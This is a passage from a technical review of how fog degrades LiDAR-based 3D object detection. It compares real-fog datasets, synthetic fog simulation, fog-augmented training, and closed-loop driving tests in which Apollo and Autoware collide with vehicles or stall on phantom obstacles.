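| LiDAR | 57.32 | 54.82 | 25.24 |
| Camera | 75.75 | 78.52 | 78.25 |
| Radar | 8.54 | 13.24 | 13.57 |

Fog barely affects radar, so the radar score should have stayed level if the scenes had been equally difficult. It rose by about 5 points, which Bijelic and colleagues attribute to simpler scenes. The drop in the LiDAR score may therefore understate how much fog harms detection. Radar is only a rough measure of scene difficulty, since its scores were very low throughout.

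The camera result is more puzzling, because dense fog hides distant cars from cameras too. Simpler scenes may explain it, and the labels may contribute. Annotators can label a car only if they can make it out in some sensor's data, so a detector isn't penalized for missing a car that fog hides from every sensor. This would make all the foggy scores somewhat too high, including those for LiDAR.

### Newer results on the same recordings

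Batten and Lomuscio repeated the clear-weather baseline in 2025 with PointRCNN, using the same training set and overlap thresholds. They merged the light and dense fog into one test set of 1,732 scans and also reported clear-weather scores for pedestrians and cyclists:

| Object | Clear | Fog | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 69.4 | 40.0 | 42% |
| Pedestrians | 32.8 | 17.5 | 47% |
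| Cyclists | 43.7 | 21.0 | 52% |

Pedestrians and cyclists lost a larger share than cars, as expected for small objects that receive few points to begin with. However, the differences are modest, and the cyclist score is again based on few examples.

The car score in fog is hard to reconcile with the 2021 result. Hahner and colleagues got 71 from PointRCNN in light fog and 45 in dense fog, so a merged score should lie between the two. Batten and Lomuscio got 40, which is lower than even the dense-fog score. They trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 80, which may explain some of the gap, and their clear-weather score was also 7 points lower. The gap between the two groups' fog scores, which came from the same detector and the same recordings, is larger than most of the differences between detectors in the 2021 table.

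### K-Radar, where scores rise in fog

The other widely used collection of real fog recordings gives the opposite result. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) contains 35,000 frames recorded in South Korea with radar, cameras and two LiDARs, in weather ranging from clear to heavy snow. Tests on it usually cover only sedans. *Towards Accurate 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather by Leveraging 4D Radar* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists recent LiDAR-only scores, taken from 2024 work by Chae, Kim and Yoon. The RTNH network, which Paek and colleagues designed for radar, also runs on LiDAR points. "Overhead" scores compare the boxes from above and ignore height.

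| Detector and input | IoU threshold | 3D AP, normal | 3D AP, fog | Overhead AP, normal | Overhead AP, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, LiDAR (2022 test) | 0.3 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 56.6 | 52.0 |
| PointPillars, LiDAR (later test) | 0.5 | 21.8 | 28.2 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| RTNH, LiDAR | 0.5 | 39.8 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 83.8 |
| RTNH, radar | 0.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 42.8 | 63.7 |

RTNH with LiDAR input scored 20 points higher in fog than in normal weather. Fog cannot increase the number of LiDAR returns from a car, so the difference must come from the scenes, the training or the fog's density.

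All the fog comes from six daytime sequences, each about a minute long, four on mountain roads and two at roadside parking places, while the normal sequences include city streets, highways and alleys lined with parked cars. Paek and colleagues say these settings make the normal scenes harder than the overcast ones. The fog sequences contain about 3,600 frames, but at ten frames a second neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so the number of different cars is probably small.

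*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) uses K-Radar to compare 13 versions of detectors that combine several sensors. All 13 also scored higher in fog than in normal weather, including two that used no LiDAR.

The fog may also have been fairly light. Paek and colleagues define it as weather in which distant objects are "dimly visible" and give no visibility in metres. The tests count only cars within 72 metres. Park and colleagues found that the weather labels poorly matched how degraded the camera images were, and re-sorted the sequences by image quality.

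The detectors tested on K-Radar had also been trained on fog, because the dataset includes every type of weather in both its training and test data. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations have this overlap and therefore reveal little about how detectors perform in weather absent from their training data. The Seeing Through Fog baselines, which were trained on clear weather, are a better test of such performance.

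One advantage of K-Radar is that its labels can include cars that the LiDAR missed entirely. Where bad weather left no LiDAR points on a car, the annotators drew the box using radar data and a dashboard camera. A detector that relies on LiDAR is therefore more likely to be penalized for missing these cars.

Comparison with radar again helps account for scene difficulty, but the results are inconsistent. RTNH's overhead score rose by 21 points in fog with radar and by 18 with LiDAR, which suggests that this fog did little harm to LiDAR. In 3D, the radar score hardly changed while the LiDAR score rose by 20. In the 2022 test, PointPillars' overhead score fell by 5 points with LiDAR while RTNH's rose by 18 with radar, although these are different networks. K-Radar is therefore weak evidence of whether, or how much, fog degrades a LiDAR detector.

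### Scores by distance

The range equation predicts that fog should harm the detection of distant objects most, but few published results give separate scores for near and distant objects. Tong and colleagues counted the LiDAR points inside the labelled boxes in K-Radar and found far fewer at long distances and in bad weather. This supports the first step of the mechanism, the loss of points, but doesn't show how many more cars a detector misses as a result.

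*ATN3D* (2026) reports detection scores in heavy fog at short and long range. The AP of L4DR, a detector that combines LiDAR with radar, was on average 28% lower at long range than at short range. L4DR used radar as well as LiDAR data, so this figure does not measure LiDAR alone. It also does not isolate the effect of fog, because detectors lose accuracy with distance in any weather, as PV-RCNN did on Waymo's recordings.

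Separating the two effects would require scores by distance for the same scene with and without fog. The car-park recordings by Ikeda and colleagues include labelled boxes and clear frames of each scene, and the researchers plan to publish detection results in a later version of their paper. But the vehicles stood only 10 to 20 metres from the sensor, so the results will not cover cars farther away.

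## Synthetic fog added to clear recordings

Synthetic fog lets researchers compare the same scene with and without fog, which road recordings do not allow. They take a scan recorded in clear weather and calculate what the same sensor would have measured in fog. Both versions contain the same cars in the same places, so any drop in a detector's score comes from the added fog. Researchers can also reuse the clear scan's annotated boxes and choose the visibility. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, for example, adds fog to KITTI at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres to find the point at which detection begins to degrade.

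The labels are also more complete than those drawn in real fog, since they include cars that the added fog hides completely.

All this depends on how closely the calculated fog resembles real fog.

### Changing one point

The algorithm that Hahner and colleagues published in 2021 handles each point of a scan separately, using the pulse model described earlier:

1. From the point's clear-air intensity and distance R₀, it works out how strong the laser pulse must have been.
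2. It weakens the object's return by the factor e^(−2αR₀).
3. It calculates the fog's return every 10 centimetres between the sensor and the object, and finds the peak.
4. If the object's return is at least as strong as the fog's peak, the point stays where it is and takes the weakened intensity.
5. If the fog's peak is stronger, the point moves along its beam to the distance of that peak and takes the peak's intensity. The algorithm then multiplies its distance by the random factor mentioned earlier, which scatters the false points.

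The table shows these steps for two points at a visibility of 50 metres. Both have a clear-air intensity of 100, and the blind zone runs from 1 to 2 metres.

| Distance in clear air | Object's return in fog | Fog's peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.7 | 0.5 | Stays at 30 m, much dimmer |
| 60 m | 0.07 | 2.1 | Moves to within a few metres of the sensor |

With these settings, the fog's peak becomes stronger than the object's return at about 39 metres, or at about 69 metres when visibility is 100 metres.

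The algorithm always keeps one of the two returns, so it never deletes a point. A car closer than the crossover distance keeps every point it had in clear air. A real sensor, however, loses any return that falls below its detection threshold. By the range equation, a surface that a sensor can just detect at 120 metres in clear air is detectable only out to 38 metres when visibility is 100 metres. In the synthetic version of that fog, the same surface would keep all its points out to 69 metres. For distant cars, this synthetic fog is probably much milder than real fog of the same visibility.

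### Other ways of adding fog

Bijelic and colleagues' simpler method, based on fog-chamber measurements, weakens each return and treats it as undetectable if it falls below a noise floor. Unlike Hahner and colleagues' method, it includes a detection threshold, but it models backscatter more roughly.

Other models replace the pulse calculation with probabilities. The fog model in *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) randomly selects points and alters them, using probabilities fitted to fog-chamber recordings. The user sets a maximum viewing distance instead of an attenuation coefficient. This method is fast and builds the loss of range directly into the model, but the fit may not hold for other sensors or for distances longer than the chamber.

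Learned models learn the effect of fog from examples. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* surveys several. Some use CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to translate between two collections of data, here clear and foggy scans, without needing matched pairs. Another, LaNoising, uses a statistical regression to predict how far away the sensor will still detect a surface. Such models can in principle pick up sensor quirks that no equation includes, but according to the survey, many make large errors in distance and intensity or need extensive training for each new setting.

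Nearly all these methods assume uniform fog. The simulator Ikeda and colleagues built for drifting fog does not, but it renders a virtual 3D scene and cannot simply alter an existing scan.

### Clear-weather detectors in synthetic fog

In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested eight detectors on KITTI scans that they had degraded in 25 ways, each at five levels of severity. They trained the detectors only on clear data and simulated the fog with Hahner and colleagues' algorithm. They scored the detectors by AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7, averaged over KITTI's three difficulty levels.

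Fog was one of the mildest problems. It lowered AP by 1.9 points on average across all detectors and severity levels, compared with 26 for simulated rain and 46 for simulated snow. PV-RCNN's AP fell by 1.6 points from 86.8 in clear air. Even at the highest severity, fog lowered AP by only 4.9 points on average across the detectors.

PV-RCNN's score fell from 43 to 22 in real dense fog at the same overlap threshold. The two tests use different recordings, and the real fog may have been denser, but these differences don't adequately explain such a large gap.

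When Li, Wang and colleagues cut clusters of points out of the objects in the same benchmark, the AP for cars fell by 15.5 points, so the detectors do not cope well with missing points. The synthetic fog must therefore have left most of the cars' points in place, as expected from the crossover distances above.

KITTI's intensity values probably made the simulated fog even milder. Li, Wang and colleagues found that about 59% of the points on cars in KITTI have a recorded intensity of zero, compared with 10% of those on pedestrians. For these points, the published algorithm calculates a pulse strength of zero, which makes both the object's return and the fog's peak zero. The algorithm moves a point only when the fog's peak is stronger than the object's return, so these points stay in place at any distance and in any fog. More than half of the points on cars may therefore have been unaffected.

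The benchmark also breaks down the detectors' errors by type, unlike the scores from real fog. Synthetic fog raised the share of reported boxes that overlapped no real object from 46.0% to 47.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues call these boxes missed detections, but they are usually called phantoms. The share of boxes that only partly overlapped an object of the right class hardly changed. Recall fell by 3.2 points, meaning that the detectors missed slightly more cars in synthetic fog.

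To check that their fog was realistic, Li, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise fog in real scans from Seeing Through Fog. It was right 80% of the time on real validation data and 92.6% of the time on synthetic foggy scans made from KITTI. In the classifier's internal features, synthetic fog was also much closer to real fog than to clear weather. This is good evidence that the synthetic scans contain recognisable signs of fog, such as noise near the sensor. But a classifier can recognise fog from that noise alone, even if the simulation leaves far too many points on a car 50 metres away. The higher accuracy on synthetic scans may also mean that synthetic fog is more uniform and easier to spot than real fog.

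Severity labels are also hard to compare between benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), which tests networks that label individual points, sets light, moderate and heavy fog at coefficients of 0.005, 0.06 and 0.2. If these are attenuation coefficients, they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 50 and 15 metres. Its moderate fog would then match the densest fog that Hahner and colleagues used for training.

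Newer work often uses KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, two benchmarks that Dong and colleagues published in 2023. They contain 27 kinds of corruption for LiDAR and cameras. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), only the validation data are corrupted, so a detector trained on the standard training set is tested on fog that was absent from its training data. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses both benchmarks. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests its method on KITTI-C and, as a useful check, on 442 real foggy samples.

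### Trained and tested on the same fog

The highest published scores for synthetic fog come from Shinde and colleagues, who mainly studied the effect of droplet size. They added fog to KITTI with Hahner and colleagues' equations, but in some versions they calculated the backscatter coefficient from droplet sizes. They then trained PV-RCNN++ on the foggy data for 200 epochs. In their summary, they report an accuracy of about 99% for cars and 73% for pedestrians.

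These two figures describe different levels of difficulty: the 99% is for easy cars and the 73% for hard pedestrians. The full results are AP scores, at an overlap threshold of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians:

| Fog | Source of backscatter value | Cars, easy | Cars, moderate | Pedestrians, moderate | Pedestrians, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Visibility | 98.85 | 90.64 | 76.81 | 73.41 |
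| Strong | Droplet sizes (gamma) | 98.10 | 91.17 | 74.45 | 71.60 |
| Moderate | Visibility | 97.91 | 91.60 | 81.82 | 78.50 |
| Moderate | Droplet sizes (gamma) | 98.93 | 91.47 | 80.17 | 77.31 |
| Moderate | Droplet sizes (Junge) | 98.92 | 91.08 | 76.06 | 72.79 |

(Gamma and Junge are two mathematical descriptions of how common each droplet size is.)

The training and test scans all contained uniform fog of the same density, with noise at about the same distance from the sensor, so the detector could learn this exact pattern and ignore it. On a road, fog density changes from minute to minute, and the distance of the noise changes with it. Shinde and colleagues did not test the detector on real fog.

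The scores are still suspiciously high. In strong fog with the droplet-based values, PV-RCNN++ averaged 93 for cars and 75 for pedestrians over the three difficulty levels. Li, Wang and colleagues got 87 and 61 from PV-RCNN on KITTI in clear air, at the same overlap thresholds. PV-RCNN++ is only slightly more accurate than PV-RCNN, and fog cannot make pedestrians easier to detect. Differences in training or scoring may explain the gap. The training and test scenes may also overlap, since Shinde and colleagues do not explain how they divided them. Without a clear-air score from the same detector, readers cannot tell how much the fog reduced accuracy.

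In strong fog, the droplet-based backscatter coefficient is 18 times the one derived from visibility, mostly because of the difference in units discussed earlier. Using the larger coefficient lowered the pedestrian score at moderate difficulty by only 2.4 points and left the car score about the same. A detector trained on a particular noise pattern can apparently tolerate a lot of it.

The effect of droplet size itself remains unclear. Switching from the gamma to the Junge description lowered the moderate pedestrian score by 4 points, but it also raised the attenuation coefficient from 0.019 to 0.026, which corresponds to a drop in visibility from about 160 metres to 114. The lower score may therefore reflect denser fog rather than the change in droplet sizes.

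### Training on synthetic fog and testing on real fog

Hahner and colleagues designed their algorithm mainly to produce training data and tested it on real fog. They trained five detectors on the clear scenes of Seeing Through Fog. For each training example, they chose at random among clear air and fog with a visibility of 600, 300, 150, 100 or 50 metres. For comparison, they repeated the training with Bijelic and colleagues' simpler simulated fog. The table gives the AP for cars at moderate difficulty and an overlap threshold of 0.5.

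| Detector | Dense fog, trained on clear data | Dense fog, trained with the simpler fog | Dense fog, trained with Hahner and colleagues' fog | Change in clear air with Hahner and colleagues' fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.00 | 46.60 | 47.38 | −0.30 |
| PointRCNN | 45.03 | 47.02 | 47.99 | +0.06 |
| SECOND | 42.99 | 43.58 | 44.01 | +0.75 |
| Part-A² | 38.15 | 41.63 | 42.75 | +0.07 |
| PointPillars | 35.23 | 38.16 | 39.14 | −0.08 |

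Training with synthetic fog raised all five detectors' scores in dense fog by 1 to 4.6 points and barely lowered their scores in clear air. The method is worth using because it requires only computing time, but it recovered just 3% to 13% of the 31 to 39 points lost to dense fog.

Some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, but their consistency across five detectors is more convincing than any single result. The same applies to the more physical simulation's lead over the simpler one, which is about 1 point or less each time.

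The benefit was less consistent for other objects and lighter fog. In dense fog, the pedestrian score rose by 5 points for PointRCNN and 4 for PointPillars, but fell for Part-A² and for PV-RCNN (from 41.92 to 40.65). In light fog, the car score rose for three detectors and fell for two.

The choice of training fog may have limited the gains. By the crossover distances calculated above, fog with a visibility of 100 metres or more moves almost no points on cars within 70 metres, which is about the detectors' maximum range on KITTI. Only the densest option, used for one training example in six, would have removed many points from cars. In the others, cars kept their shape and only became dimmer, while noise replaced the distant background. The detectors were therefore trained on many examples with added noise, but few in which a car had only a handful of points.

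### A cheaper imitation of fog

In 2025, Batten and Lomuscio tried to get the same benefit without simulating fog. Their method moves the dimmest and most distant points in a clear scan along their beams to a ring close to the sensor. This copies the most visible effect of Hahner and colleagues' algorithm without calculating any returns.

They then apply adversarial training, in which a second procedure alters each training example in whatever way most increases the network's error. In their best version, the procedure could shift each coordinate of a point by at most 0.1% of its value, or 3 centimetres at 30 metres. The network learns from the altered scan, and the procedure looks for new weaknesses in the next round. They hope that a network trained on small worst-case changes will also perform better in fog.

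The table compares the resulting PointRCNN detectors with the clear-weather baseline reported earlier, at moderate difficulty and in real fog:

| Training data | Cars, fog | Cars, clear | Pedestrians, fog | Cyclists, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40.0 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| Simulated fog only | 31.9 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Clear and simulated fog | 43.3 | 69.7 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| Adversarial only | 36.3 | 68.1 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
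| Clear and adversarial | 45.1 | 72.8 | 30.4 | 19.9 |

Training on simulated fog alone made the detector worse, even in real fog, so training also needs clear examples. Combining clear and adversarial data gave the best results for cars and pedestrians, about 2 and 6 points better than the physical simulation, respectively. Cyclist detection was slightly worse with either mixture than with clear data alone, though the test data contained few cyclists.

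A crude ring of displaced points thus worked at least as well as a numerical model of the returning pulse, which suggests that the detectors learned little from the finer physics. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to fog. The adversarial mixture raised the car score in clear air by 3.4 points too, and more varied training data can improve a detector in any weather.

### What the Clear2Fog study tested

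*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, published in May 2026, introduces Clear2Fog, a program that adds matching fog to camera images and LiDAR scans. For LiDAR, the program reuses Hahner and colleagues' algorithm. The study shows the result on an example scan but does not train a LiDAR detector. All its detection scores are for camera images, so they are at most indirect evidence about LiDAR detection.

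The main experiment used up to 270,000 images from Waymo. Detectors trained on 75% of the images with a mixture of fog densities did about as well in synthetic fog as detectors trained on all the images with a single density. The difference was not significant in three of four statistical comparisons, but three training runs per setting are too few to reliably detect a small difference. If the result carries over to LiDAR, researchers should vary the fog density, as Hahner and colleagues did.

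Training on synthetic fog did not help when the detectors were tested on real fog without further training. On 1,140 foggy images from Seeing Through Fog, the detector trained on clear images scored 6.5 out of 100, and those trained on synthetic fog scored 6.3 and 5.9. Training on a few hundred of the real images instead gave a score of 25.5 on the rest. Much of that improvement probably comes from learning the new cameras and roads rather than the fog.

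Synthetic fog was slightly more useful for pretraining networks before they trained on real images. At the standard learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, pretraining on Waymo images with synthetic fog lowered the final score. At ten times that rate, the score rose to 26.1 with the same pretraining and to 26.7 with pretraining on Multifog KITTI, an older synthetic dataset. Only the pretrained networks used the higher rate, so some of this gain of about 1 point may be due to the rate itself.

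In the same study, 22 people also compared images from Clear2Fog and Multifog KITTI, and they judged Clear2Fog's more realistic 93% of the time. However, Clear2Fog's images gave no better detection scores. Fog that looks realistic to people is not necessarily better training data, so there is reason to be cautious about LiDAR simulations that researchers have checked mainly by eye.

### Why the gains are small

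Training cannot restore points lost to fog. If fog removes every point from 45 of 100 labelled cars, the AP cannot exceed 55, except through lucky guesses. The improved detectors may already be fairly close to such a limit. In dense fog, the two best, PV-RCNN and PointRCNN, reached APs of 47 and 48, while the two weakest, Part-A² and PointPillars, gained the most.

Imperfect simulation is the other likely cause, and an experiment with smoke suggests it matters. In *Physically-Based LiDAR Smoke Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026), Zheng, Guo and colleagues recorded cars and pedestrians in real smoke from canisters. They trained detectors on Waymo data, either unaltered or mixed with scans containing simulated fog or simulated smoke. Their smoke model calculates how a plume rises and swirls, and places the plume against the side of a vehicle.

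In heavy smoke, PV-RCNN scored 35.3 for cars when trained without simulation, 38.8 with Hahner and colleagues' simulated fog and 44.5 with simulated smoke. PointPillars fell from 10.6 to 7.3 with the fog but rose to 27.0 with the smoke. Training that matched the real conditions improved the scores far more than training with uniform fog. Smoke is patchy and may leave more points on a car than dense fog does, so the same improvement may not be possible in fog.

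Synthetic fog is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector will lose on the road. Accuracy falls in both synthetic and real fog, but the losses in the benchmark were several times too small. Synthetic fog also does not reliably show which detector is most vulnerable. In the benchmark, PointRCNN lost more than twice as much as PV-RCNN or SECOND, whereas all three lost between 31 and 32 points in real dense fog. Synthetic fog is more useful for training, where even a rough imitation helps a little.

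To find out how much a detector can still gain from better training, researchers could count the points inside each labelled box in real fog and score the detector separately on cars that still have at least a few points. If it already finds most of these cars, better synthetic fog will add little, and further gains will have to come from the sensor. If it misses many of them, better training could still help.

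## From detection errors to driving errors: tests in simulation

A detector's score on recorded frames does not show whether a car that relies on it will drive safely, because the software that plans the car's path can tolerate an error or make its effects worse. Li, He and colleagues give the example of a vehicle 30 metres away whose reported box is much too small, an error that may not change the planned path at all. Driving software also tracks objects from frame to frame, so it can usually compensate for a single missed detection. But if the detector misses a slower car ahead for several seconds, the software may speed up, which closes the gap faster and increases the distance the car needs to stop. Recordings don't capture these responses, because the car follows the same route whatever the detector reports.

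An open-loop test runs the software on recordings, while a closed-loop test lets it drive. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared the two by putting 16 detectors into the same driving software in CARLA, the simulator introduced earlier. The detectors' open-loop scores predicted driving quality well, with a correlation of 0.85 for the best-known combined score. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which looked at complete driving systems, found correlations even weaker than earlier studies had reported. A better detector probably leads to better driving, but a ranking of detectors doesn't show how many collisions result when fog cuts a detector's AP from 77 to 46. Measuring that requires closed-loop tests in fog.

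### A driving simulator with fog in the LiDAR data

CARLA's fog changes the camera images but not the LiDAR data. In 2024 Li, He and colleagues published AutoSVT, a test platform that adds fog to the LiDAR data. For each laser beam, CARLA supplies the distance and reflectivity of the first solid surface. AutoSVT uses the pulse model described earlier to calculate the weakened return from that surface and the return from the fog, then records the higher peak as the point. The driving software receives the point cloud and sends back steering and braking commands. CARLA then moves the car, and the cycle repeats.

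Detailed simulation runs slower than real time, but industrial driving software reads the time from the computer's clock, so it would issue far more commands per simulated second than in a real car. Some failures would then be artefacts of this mismatch. To prevent this, AutoSVT intercepts the software's requests for the time and returns the simulator's time instead.

Li, He and colleagues first placed vehicles around the simulated car and ran PV-RCNN on the point clouds. As the fog thickened, the detector's range shrank. In the densest fog, it also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians close to the car. The road recordings could hardly reveal such phantoms, because their labels cover only a narrow view ahead. However, the researchers present these results only in a figure showing one scene at several fog densities. They did not count the phantoms or missed vehicles, and they do not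 say what data they trained the detector on.

Falsely detected objects affect a planner only if their confidence scores are high enough. *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Alavi, Illing and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on simulated foggy scans from CARLA. The detectors reported false objects, but with scores so low that the software would discard them.

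### Pass rates with fog on one sensor or both

The main driving test used three systems that combine camera and LiDAR data: InterFuser, TransFuser and TF++. All three are end-to-end, meaning that their neural networks plan a path from sensor data without a separate detector such as PV-RCNN. Li, He and colleagues chose eight scenarios from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark built around common types of crash, and ran each one ten times per condition. They tested the foggy conditions separately with CARLA's own fog, which affects only the camera, and with AutoSVT's, which also affects the LiDAR. The table gives the share of runs that each system passed.

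| System | Clear | 200 m, camera only | 200 m, camera and LiDAR | 50 m, camera only | 50 m, camera and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 82.5% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 76.3% | 50.0% |
| TransFuser | 77.5% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 68.8% | 45.0% |
| TF++ | 71.3% | 63.8% | 48.8% | 57.5% | 41.3% |

At a visibility of 50 metres, InterFuser's performance fell by about 6 percentage points with fog in the camera data alone, and by another 26 when fog was added to the LiDAR data. For every system, adding LiDAR fog at 200 metres reduced performance more than camera fog alone did at 50 metres. A test that leaves the LiDAR data clear can therefore make a system look much safer in fog than it is.

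The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the pass rate fell in all six comparisons. Each pass rate comes from 80 runs, ten per scenario, but runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. If one scenario changed from ten passes to none, the rate would fall by 12.5 points. InterFuser's 26-point drop could therefore come from two or three scenarios, and Li, He and colleagues do not break down the results by scenario.

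The simulated sensor may also produce too much noise. Li, He and colleagues describe no detection threshold, so a beam into open space could return a fog point however weak the backscatter. Real sensors vary in how many fog points they register, and one of the three that Linnhoff and colleagues tested outdoors registered almost none. Without a threshold, the simulation also removes too few object points, because objects closer than the crossover distance keep points that a real sensor would lose. The three driving systems had probably never been trained on fog noise, since they learned to drive in CARLA. Some training on foggy scans might have recovered part of the lost driving performance.

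Like AP, a pass rate also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A car that hits a pedestrian and a car that never moves off both fail. The Leaderboard's usual driving score has the same drawback because, as *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) explains, it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Other scores can reward a car for standing still. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the comfort score of Bench2Drive, the dominant closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent stationary. Such a score would be misleading in fog, where phantom objects can stop a car for no reason.

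### How Apollo crashed and got stuck

Li, He and colleagues also tested Apollo 8.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate modules for perception, planning and control, so a failure is easier to trace to its cause. The researchers tested it with a search that alters an ordinary scene step by step until something goes wrong, rather than with fixed scenarios.

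Each search starts with a new route in fog with 30 metres of visibility. The program then makes a random change, such as adding a vehicle or pedestrian, replacing one with a different model, changing a vehicle's speed, or altering the sunlight or the water on the road. It favours five conditions that the researchers had already found dangerous: a slower vehicle ahead, standing water, small road users, tall vehicles and slopes. After each run it calculates a score from the number of missed and phantom detections, the time other road users spend inside the fog noise, and the smallest distance between them and the car. It keeps changes that make the run more dangerous and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck on one kind of scene.

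In one example, the car was turning right on an empty road. The search added a vehicle in front, changed noon to night, slowed the added vehicle down and finally replaced it with a smaller one. Apollo failed to recognise the smaller vehicle properly and hit it. In 100 simulations in the same fog, this method found about four times as many failures as DriveFuzz, an earlier search program.

The AutoSVT project page lists 14 fog-related failures and how far visibility must fall for each to occur. Ten are collisions, and in the other four the car stops or has to take a detour. Six of the 14 occur when visibility falls to only 150 metres, in much thinner fog than the 50-metre visibility at which road traffic is severely disrupted.

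In simulated fog, Apollo failed to detect a truck ahead and drove into it. Li, He and colleagues attribute this to fog noise that lay at about the truck's height and overlapped with its points. Apollo did not collide in clear weather, or in fog when they replaced the truck with a shorter car, so the fog and the vehicle's shape probably both contributed. The height explanation is weaker because the simulated noise lay higher than many trucks, and the project page describes the same vehicle as a jeep.

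A pedestrian stepped into the road as the car was turning right. Apollo did not detect the pedestrian and hit them, but it avoided the collision when the researchers repeated the scenario in clear weather. Two more collisions on the list involve motorcycles, which are also small and return few points.

As the car climbed a slope, the noise gathered in front of it, as happens near the crest of a hill, and Apollo failed to detect the vehicle ahead. In a separate case, Apollo hit a vehicle while driving downhill.

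At a tunnel entrance with 50 metres of visibility, Apollo stopped for a long time because it detected a false obstacle. It had taken noise in the tunnel mouth and the stone wall to the left of the entrance for one large object. No collision followed in the simulation, but a car that stops without warning at a tunnel entrance in dense fog endangers the traffic behind it.

Apollo detected a truck standing in the lane to the left, but the noise distorted the truck's box, making it so large that it appeared to block the car's own lane. As a result, the car would not move forward. In an AP score, a detection like this might count as a slightly inaccurate box.

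In one case on the list, the camera rather than the LiDAR caused the failure by mistaking a wall for a vehicle. The page also describes six failures that it does not attribute to fog, including one in which Apollo misjudged its lane and missed a turn.

When Li, He and colleagues replaced Apollo with Autoware.Universe, another open-source system, they could hardly test it. Whenever visibility was below 100 metres, Autoware mistook fog noise for obstacles and malfunctioned, so they stopped testing. The fog was calculated with the same equations for both systems, but the main problem was phantom obstacles for Autoware and missed vehicles for Apollo, so the dominant error depends heavily on the software.

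These results don't give an accident rate. The search stops when it finds a failure, so the share of runs that end badly reflects how well the search works, not how often fog causes crashes. The software was also flawed to begin with. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested Autoware.Universe in 14 basic simulated traffic scenarios, with no mention of fog, and the software passed six. Li, He and colleagues tested versions of Apollo and Autoware from 2023 or earlier, and both have changed since.

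Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) separate the two causes more strictly in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran Apollo through each simulated scenario with and without a sensor fault, and attributed a safety violation to the fault only if Apollo drove safely without it. Their LiDAR faults include rain, mist or mud on the sensor's surface, but not fog in the air. They also reproduced more than 60% of the violations on a real vehicle running Apollo, so failures found in a simulator are often not just artefacts of the simulation. Li, He and colleagues report a comparison with clear weather for only two of the Apollo cases described above, the truck and the pedestrian.

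### When slowing down is not enough

If fog only shortened the range of detection, a car could compensate by driving slowly enough to stop within that range. Alavi and colleagues calculated this speed for a car with a Velodyne HDL-64E approaching a stationary black car, such as the last one in a traffic jam, using the LiDAR equation to work out the sensor's range. At a visibility of 50 metres, they put the highest safe speed at 66 kilometres per hour on a dry road and 33 on a wet one. They therefore argue that manufacturers need not switch off automated driving completely in fog. Two of the researchers worked for Valeo, which makes LiDARs.

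The safe speed for a dry road is based on a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, which stops the car within about 17 metres. The calculation appears to leave no time for the system to react. Allowing half a second would lower the safe speed to about 50 kilometres per hour, which is also the German speed limit in such fog. On a wet road, with half the deceleration, a car can stop within 17 metres from about 47 kilometres per hour, so the published figure of 33 seems too low unless it includes a margin that the study does not mention.

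Several of Apollo's failures do not fit this picture, because Apollo detected a vehicle at a distance and lost it as it came closer:

- The car planned to change lanes and turn right behind a slower vehicle. Apollo detected the vehicle while it was far away. During the lane change the gap shrank, the vehicle entered the fog noise around the car, and Apollo lost it and drove into it. The project page gives a visibility of 100 metres for this case.
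- An ambulance and the car were merging at a junction. Apollo recognised the ambulance at first but no longer did so at close range, and drove on into it. The visibility was 50 metres.
- The car was following another vehicle, also at 50 metres' visibility. Apollo lost the vehicle as the gap closed and hit it.

Li, He and colleagues describe the sequence behind such collisions. The car slows down when it first detects the vehicle ahead but is still moving faster, so the gap keeps shrinking. Once the other vehicle is inside the noise, the detector may miss it. With no vehicle detected ahead, the software no longer keeps the car's speed down and may accelerate.

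Attenuation cannot explain this, since a nearer vehicle sends back more light. In the pulse model, at a visibility of 50 metres, a normally reflective car 8 metres ahead is closer than the crossover distance, so the sensor should still record points from its paintwork. But beams that pass just over or beside the car produce false points from the fog, and beams that strike its windows or tyres may do the same. The detector then receives plenty of real points, but they are mixed with false ones at similar distances, and the outline no longer resembles a car. Unlike the loss of distant cars, this error would arise in the detector rather than the sensor.

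If that is right, the danger depends on how far from the sensor the noise appears. In Linnhoff and colleagues' measurements, the Blickfeld's noise extended to distances where a car could easily be in slow traffic, while the Ouster's usually stayed closer to the sensor than a vehicle ahead would get.

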